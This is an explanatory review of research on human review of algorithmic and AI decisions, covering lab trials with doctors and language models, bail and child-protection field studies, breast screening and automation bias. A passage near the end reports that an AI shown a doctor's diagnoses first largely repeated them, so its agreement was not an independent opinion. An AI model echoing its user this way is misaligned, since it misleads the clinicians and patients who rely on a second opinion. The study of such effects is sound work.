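In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied what happens when people may adjust an algorithm's prediction but have no information that the algorithm lacks. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Each participant predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles with details such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

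Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked recommendations that differed by no more than two percentiles. One group had to submit whatever the chosen source recommended, while the other could change it first.

When participants could adjust an algorithm's recommendations, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst recommendations, they tended to change them less. Participants who had to submit the recommendations unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions.

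A reviewer who misses small errors but stops disasters could still be valuable, but these participants did the opposite. One likely reason is that the model made its largest errors on students with misleading profiles, and the participants saw the same profiles. A teacher who knew the students might have done better. The participants also never learned whether their changes had helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a reviewer with neither expertise nor extra information, but weaker evidence about professionals who have both.

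Sele and Chugunova see a trade-off, because people are more willing to use an algorithm if they keep some control over it. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, they add that the balance depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the reviewer is and whether the reviewer can understand the information the algorithm used. If doctors would otherwise ignore an accurate system, letting them adjust its output could raise overall accuracy, even if most of their adjustments were mistakes. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person.

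### Doctors and language models

Doctors have the expertise that Sele and Chugunova's participants lacked. In most trials, language models have improved doctors' decisions, but doctors using AI have not clearly outperformed the AI alone.

The trial that drew attention to this dates from 2024 and tested GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to the model hardly changed the doctors' results, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

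Stubbornness doesn't fully explain this. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about the patient's care. The doctors could revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's or questioning it themselves. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Goh and colleagues also describe a trial on treatment decisions in which doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 in that trial spent longer on their cases.

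Doctors came closer to the AI's accuracy when they worked with it in a more structured way. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians with the usual resources were right 75% of the time. With the AI, they were right 85% of the time if its opinion came first and 82% if theirs did. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the assisted clinicians and the AI was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real gap of five points.

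*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the override formula. In the study, 46 doctors who treat skin conditions answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%.

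The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so r was about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so f was about 10%. The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the ratio of r to f was only 3.2, and it had to be more than 7 for them to improve on this AI. If they had accepted every answer the AI gave, 36 more decisions would have been right.

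Most of that loss came from under-reliance. In 61 of the 67 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and she didn't adopt the AI's correct one. In the other six, she abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared. In another 17 cases, a doctor abandoned a correct answer because of the AI's wrong one. That is over-reliance, but it doesn't explain why the doctors did worse than the AI, since the AI alone would have got those cases wrong too. Training doctors only to be more sceptical might make under-reliance, the larger problem, worse.

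Doctors also leave out good advice when they write a full treatment plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a randomised trial of 101 American doctors, run in April 2026. The cases came from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with the language model GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The scoring gave severe potential harms 24 times the weight of mild ones, so it reflects what matters for patients better than plain accuracy does.

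Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Doctors using GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they often omitted appropriate steps it had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors and the model as they had used it. The doctors therefore knew useful things that the model had missed, but by keeping only the advice they liked, as doctors usually do, they lost more than their own knowledge added.

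A smaller trial suggests that the effect of AI assistance depends on how hard the case is. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses in about half of them. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The assistant helped most with the hardest cases, while accuracy fell by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers ranked difficulty by how often unassisted doctors had failed, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

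Assisted doctors did about as well as the assistant alone in this trial, but even alone, the assistant worked from a conversation that the doctor led. If she hadn't asked about a symptom, the assistant might not have had that information. A doctor can contribute a lot to a diagnosis by gathering information, even if she adds little by reviewing the AI's conclusion.

The other trials largely leave this contribution out because they give the doctor and the model much the same description of the patient. The doctor can't notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. This makes the comparison a fair test of reasoning, but it removes most of the broken-leg cases, where a human reviewer should be most useful. Judges and caseworkers who override algorithms may also have information that the algorithm lacks, and only studies of real decisions can show whether they use it well.

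### Talking with the AI

The best evidence that people and AI can be more accurate together than either is alone comes from people who could talk with the AI instead of just receiving its verdict. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, some given alone and others in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time alone, and people working with it did better than that. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 39% of the time alone, yet working with it improved people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points.

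People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. They may have used it to clarify a question or check one step of their reasoning. Those who were better at working out what information the AI had gained more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. Compared with people working without the AI, they did better when it was right and worse on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made if they had always known whether to follow the AI.

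This contrast may explain some of the disagreement between studies, but it doesn't prove that conversation made the difference, since the two experiments also used different tasks, people and AI systems. GPT-4o's 71% also left plenty of room for improvement. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial could talk with GPT-5.4 as much as they liked, but most barely did. The result matters for human review because most systems that ask a reviewer to accept, change or reject a decision are closer to the older experiment. For example, a loan officer who can only accept or override a refusal can't ask the model to reconsider the missed payment.

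### As the AI gets better

A better AI usually improves its human partner's performance. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, AI raised people's performance much more where the AI was the stronger of the two. But a better AI also raises the ratio a reviewer needs to improve on its answers. For the skin-care questions, Chanda and colleagues used an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers, and the doctors needed a ratio above 7. The same system running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time on the larger set of questions from which they drew their sample, so the doctors would have needed a ratio above 13 to improve on it.

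Their ratio would not necessarily have stayed at 3.2. If a better model mainly avoids obvious mistakes, its remaining errors will be harder to spot, and the ratio may fall just as the requirement rises. But if the model makes mistakes no doctor would make, they could be easy to catch. Doctors who learn that the model is usually right may also override it less, which reduces both r and f. The trials so far don't show which effect is larger, because none has followed the same reviewers from a weaker model to a stronger one.

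An AI may also be less accurate in use than in tests. Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the recommended treatment, and every model's performance fell. If a system scores 99% in testing but only 90% at a new hospital, the ratio a reviewer needs drops from 99 to 9. Reviewers can therefore be more useful when a system is new to a hospital, or when the patients change, than after years of good results there. The hospital has to keep measuring the AI's accuracy to know which situation it is in.

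A second language model can also do the review instead of a human. Wu and colleagues had language models check each other's medical advice, and this reduced potential harm when a strong model did the final review. Checks by a model from a different company worked better than self-review, probably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes. A hospital that wants more accurate advice can therefore compare a doctor's review with a second model's, or combine independent judgements by a fixed rule. The doctor's advantage is greatest when she can examine the patient or ask about something that nobody has typed in.

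## Human overrides in courts, hospitals and child protection

A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a child-protection worker hears the person who calls to report a family. An algorithm that works from official records doesn't have this information. Economists call it private information because the decision-maker has it and the algorithm doesn't. Studies of real decisions can show how useful it is, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because often nobody learns what the right decision would have been.

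### Bail and the missing outcomes

In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting whether he will miss a court date or commit another crime. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30, while an algorithm would have released 20 of those she jailed and jailed 20 of those she released. Researchers can look up how the 20 she released behaved, but not how the 20 she jailed would have behaved at home. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the people whom an earlier decision selected.

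Researchers could estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released from the outcomes of released defendants who look the same on paper. This method assumes that the judge's private information is worthless, which is what the researchers are trying to test. For example, a judge may have jailed a man because she heard him threaten a witness. On paper he resembles people she released, so the method might count her decision as a mistake.

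Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this problem by using the largely random assignment of cases to judges in New York City. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Since both see similar defendants, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that an algorithm rates as riskiest, and count the missed court dates among the other 80, whose outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them. If these 80 miss fewer court dates than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than she did.

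Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm could reduce misconduct before trial by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 40% without increasing misconduct. They also trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the case file, and the predicted decisions were better than the actual ones. The judges' departures from their own usual practice therefore did more harm than good on average, even though the judges had everything in the file plus whatever they noticed in court. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. For example, a defendant's appearance may influence a judge without predicting misconduct.

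The judges in this study did not see the algorithm's predictions, so the study compares judges with the algorithm and does not measure overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who received recommendations and could override them. Its data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

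When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most did no better than if they had picked recommendations to override at random. Overriding at random gives a ratio of 1 in the earlier override formula, so it can't improve on any algorithm that is right more than half the time.

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. Taking away all judges' discretion would therefore sacrifice these judges' better decisions, although in this city the gains would have outweighed that loss. The study covers one city and one tool, so the 10% figure may not apply elsewhere.

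### A trial in which the judge did better

Kosuke Imai and colleagues found a different result in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). They randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk score before deciding whether to require cash bail.

Random assignment makes missing outcomes less of a problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same number in each would misbehave if released without cash bail. If 80 of those released misbehave in the group without scores but only 60 in the group with scores, researchers can tell that the judge required bail from 20 more of the people who would have misbehaved, without knowing which people they were.

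The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This second comparison is less direct, because when the judge required bail from someone the algorithm would have released, nobody saw what would have happened without bail.

The conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues is probably due partly to the different algorithms. The Wisconsin score uses a few facts about a defendant's age and criminal record, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a large set of past cases. The studies also define correct decisions differently. Neither result shows that judges are generally better or worse than algorithms.

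A recommendation can also affect a judge's decision without giving her new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges got explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases a defendant on a tool's advice may expect less blame if the defendant then commits a crime.

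Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. So judges may accept or override a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

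### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

The strongest field evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses the child-protection tool that Green treats as an exception. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has scored most cases from 1 to 20 using official records about the family. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will remove the child from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, although a screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

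The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero for facts such as a family's past contact with the authorities, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners saw and did. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the county was legally required to investigate.

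The screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different reports afterwards, so they were not simply ignoring it. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The social workers' later decisions support these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

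The screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mandatory labels that the fault had wrongly assigned, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, by not investigating those cases. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that the screeners noticed overestimates.

The call workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They could hear what the caller said, which the tool never used, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not test each factor separately.

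This limits what the study shows about private information. A screener who corrected a score because she saw the family's true history was only repairing a data fault, since a working version of the tool would have had the same history. If she relied on something the caller said, she added information that even a working tool would have lacked. The study can't show how often each happened. It also measures errors against the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The social workers' decisions are a better check, but they also have selective labels, because nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners closed.

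When an investigation should have been mandatory, screeners investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference in these cases, it can't explain why the share of them investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. The score may have had an effect that the data were too sparse to reveal, or something else may have changed at the same time.

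Still, the study establishes that trained staff handling real reports of child abuse prevented many of the errors the fault would otherwise have caused, even though they had no warning that anything was wrong. A laboratory experiment could not have established this.

### Breast screening

Hospitals can run randomised trials more easily than courts can, but a trial can show what the human reviewer adds only if it also measures how the AI would have done alone.

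The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists, with no AI-alone group. In the AI group, one radiologist read the exams that the AI rated low-risk and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

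The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the usual kind, and it did.

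The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, against 262 without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the two groups were almost the same size, most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Early treatment may save some of these women's lives, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

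Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every exam. For the same reason, the trial can't show that radiologists were needed. It showed augmentation, meaning that radiologists did better with AI than without it. The AI might have done just as well alone, or it might have raised many false alarms that the radiologists dismissed.

AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes an earlier Swedish study in which AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, both performed about as well as two radiologists. In a 2026 trial summarised by Cancer.fr (2026), no human read the exams that the AI classed as low-risk. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, but the share of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%. The extra callbacks must have come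 from exams that radiologists did read, since the AI had cleared the others. These results suggest that radiologists add little by reading exams the AI confidently considers normal. They are more likely to contribute by reading the suspicious exams, where somebody has to decide which women need further tests.

### AI-drafted heart-scan reports

The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested an AI that drafts reports on echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). The trial was planned to use 1,200 past scans from the US health system Kaiser Permanente, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*. An AI, a sonographer (who performs the scan) or a cardiologist wrote each draft, and a second cardiologist finalised it without knowing its source. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that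 the finalising cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones.

Cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, according to *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026), so they clearly didn't approve everything they saw. But this trial had no AI-alone group either, and no independent measure of whether the final reports were right. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), defines accuracy as the share of drafts that the cardiologist did not substantially change. By that definition, the AI would be 100% accurate if cardiologists signed every draft unread, and its accuracy would fall whenever a cardiologist introduced a substantial error into a correct draft.

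The cardiologists didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each draft, so prejudice for or against AI should not have affected the comparison. Anchoring could still have affected it by making cardiologists change good and bad drafts at more similar rates, which would make it easier for the AI to look as good as people.

The overall figure also doesn't show differences that matter to patients. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told O'Sullivan that the AI did about as well as sonographers but not as well as cardiologists. It was better at assessing how well the heart pumps and worse at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Underestimating this condition could delay a needed valve replacement.

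The time saved also depends on what the AI draft is compared with. Cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, against an estimated 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. In ordinary practice, though, they often start from a sonographer's draft, which took them 4.7 minutes to review, only 8 seconds longer than an AI draft.

In a related task, detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), cardiologists helped by an AI were right 69.2% of the time, while the AI alone was right 77.3% of the time, according to AJMC (2025). The test covered reading recordings, not patient care.

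### What private information is worth

In the bail studies, private information made most judges' decisions worse, because they mixed it with impressions that predicted little. It improved the decisions of a few judges and of many Allegheny screeners. These studies suggest that people override well when they know a specific fact, such as a family's missing history, that the algorithm lacks or has wrong and that helps predict the outcome. A general feeling about a defendant usually isn't such a fact. No study has sorted overrides by reason to test this directly.

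A judge's feeling about a defendant may also reflect prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, they found no sign that screeners' willingness to follow the tool added to racial disparities in this way.

Even useful information may help with only one kind of error. The Allegheny screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An organisation that knows only how often staff override a tool will not discover such a pattern.

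The person must also be free to act on what she knows. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studied US immigration detention after June 2017, when the government's risk tool stopped recommending release for anyone. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain people, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Officers could still consider each person's circumstances, but this did little to offset the change in the tool.

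## How well do people notice that the AI is wrong?

A reviewer has to suspect an error before she can correct it, and usually nothing marks the AI's wrong outputs. In most experiments, people catch some of the AI's errors but miss many that they would not have made on their own. Experts miss them too, including doctors who have taken a course on how AI fails.

### How errors get through

If software labels a mammogram normal when it shows a small tumour, the label anchors the radiologist's judgement. When she sees a faint white patch that could be a tumour or ordinary dense tissue, she is more inclined to take it for tissue because that fits the label.

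She also has less reason to keep looking, because she no longer has to search the whole image before calling it clear. She only has to check whether the software's "normal" seems right, and a few healthy-looking areas may satisfy her. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in computerised cockpits. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots tended to "remember" signs that they had expected but that had never appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so telling a reviewer that she is responsible may not make her more careful.

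Well-written output may tempt reviewers more to check it only quickly. NYU Langone Health in New York tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of these than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors found more mistakes in the ones that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

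Attention also suffers when errors are rare. People who search for something uncommon, such as fraud or a medical abnormality, miss a larger share of it than they would if it were common. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, call this the prevalence effect. A good AI's errors are also rare. If it is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who reads 50 exams a day sees one error every two days on average, and she may never learn about the ones she misses. As the AI improves, she may therefore correct a smaller share of its errors, even if they are no harder to see.

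Even if she does notice the patch and thinks it looks suspicious, she still has to choose between her own judgement and the software's, and it can be quite reasonable to doubt herself first. Say she is right 80% of the time alone, she believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. In a yes-or-no decision, they disagree when exactly one of them is right:

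AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases

AI wrong, doctor right: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of cases

So they disagree in 22.4% of cases, and the AI is right in 86% of those (19.2 out of 22.4). She should usually defer to the AI, as long as its 96% accuracy figure is correct.

If the AI breaks down, this reasoning fails. She can't tell from any single case that this has happened, but she will disagree with the AI more often. If its accuracy drops to 50%, she and the AI will disagree in half of all cases, and if it is always wrong, in 80%. She could therefore detect the failure by counting disagreements, without learning the right answers. This works only if she treats a disagreement as possible evidence that the AI is wrong, not just that she is.

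### Earlier evidence from cockpits and mammograms

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants were 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, and that the response rates of those with the computer were not "even close" to those of students who relied on the instruments alone.

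However, *Automation*, a related report that compared the same events with and without an aid, found that people did modestly better with the aid when it worked properly. The harm came from its failures. The report also concluded that errors of omission did not reflect general complacency, because they depended on having the aid.

That experiment used students and a simple simulator, so it couldn't show how experienced professionals would do. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging results. They believed an AI was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but some of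 the later ones were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Moderately experienced radiologists chose the right category for only 24.8% of these mammograms. Very experienced ones did so for 45.5%, more than 36 percentage points lower than when the suggestion was right.

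Experience provided more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which asked nine readers to look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). On some scans, the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each level had only three readers, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. But experts may well be better at resisting an error they can recognise on sight than one about where a case belongs on a scale.

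### When a reliable system starts to fail

In these experiments the AI was right on some cases and wrong on others. A system may also work well for months and then get worse, for example because a hospital changes its equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice the change.

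Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The researchers actually controlled its recommendations, which were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last set, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they judged. The other half recorded their own answer first and could then revise it, a form of cognitive forcing.

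Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. They corrected many of the AI's errors, since their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. Among participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of initial answers showed no significant decline, so tiredness or harder sounds are unlikely to explain the fall. From the second set on, participants' final answers were less accurate than these unassisted ones, so they would have done better without the AI.

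Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, and overriding it always gave the right answer, so the 58% accuracy is also the share of errors that participants overrode. A participant who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite each time.

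Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and it seems to have hurt in the last set. Those who judged first were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first also lost confidence in their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI, which is the pattern in the calculation above. This explanation is tentative because they had not planned the analysis to test it.

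Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the sample, and only 23% were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 cases, which were always shown in the same order, and participants had little to go on besides the recordings. A real failure would probably be subtler and harder to spot, but a doctor on a ward could also examine the patient. The study is good evidence that people can overlook even a drastic failure, but weaker evidence of how often doctors would do so at work. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to watch for such failures, because they can monitor many cases at once.

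If the doctor gives the AI her first judgement, the AI may simply repeat it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the trial in *From Tool to Teammate*. When the AI had received the doctor's three suggested diagnoses, its answer included all of them 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the two lists matched that closely only 3% of the time. The AI's agreement may therefore not be an independent second opinion.

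### Training and warnings

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

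Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

Doctors who received only accurate recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those who received some with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six recommendations were accurate for both groups, so the effect of an error was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the errors lowered scores by between 23 and 28 points in the cases that contained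 them. These averages include all the doctors, although only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Doctors without any training might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. In a 2023 US trial that Bihorac also describes, bad advice was worse, with biased predictions lowering clinicians' accuracy to 11.3 points below their unaided level.

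A warning about a particular answer may be more useful than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the combined assessments of three language models of different kinds. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors got both kinds of information together, so the trial can't separate their effects. But doctors can't use a model's general accuracy to work out which of six answers to distrust, so the traffic light probably accounted for most of the difference.

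The way the AI's accuracy is described can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. On the type of image for which the AI gave wrong advice, people made errors 29% of the time if they heard nothing about its accuracy, 20% if they heard that it was 80% correct, and 13% if they heard that it was 20% wrong. The last two descriptions are equivalent, but hearing "20% wrong" made people more careful without making them do worse when the AI was right. Few interventions reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. However, the task was far simpler than a diagnosis, and anyone who looked closely could see the right answer.

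Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy AI less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their own notes. A computer program could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors caught the chatbot's errors, since they could have left out its good advice too.

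### Learning from results that contradict the AI

Doctors who miss an AI's error may still notice it when they see how their patients do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied whether doctors use this information, in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to treat each one. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

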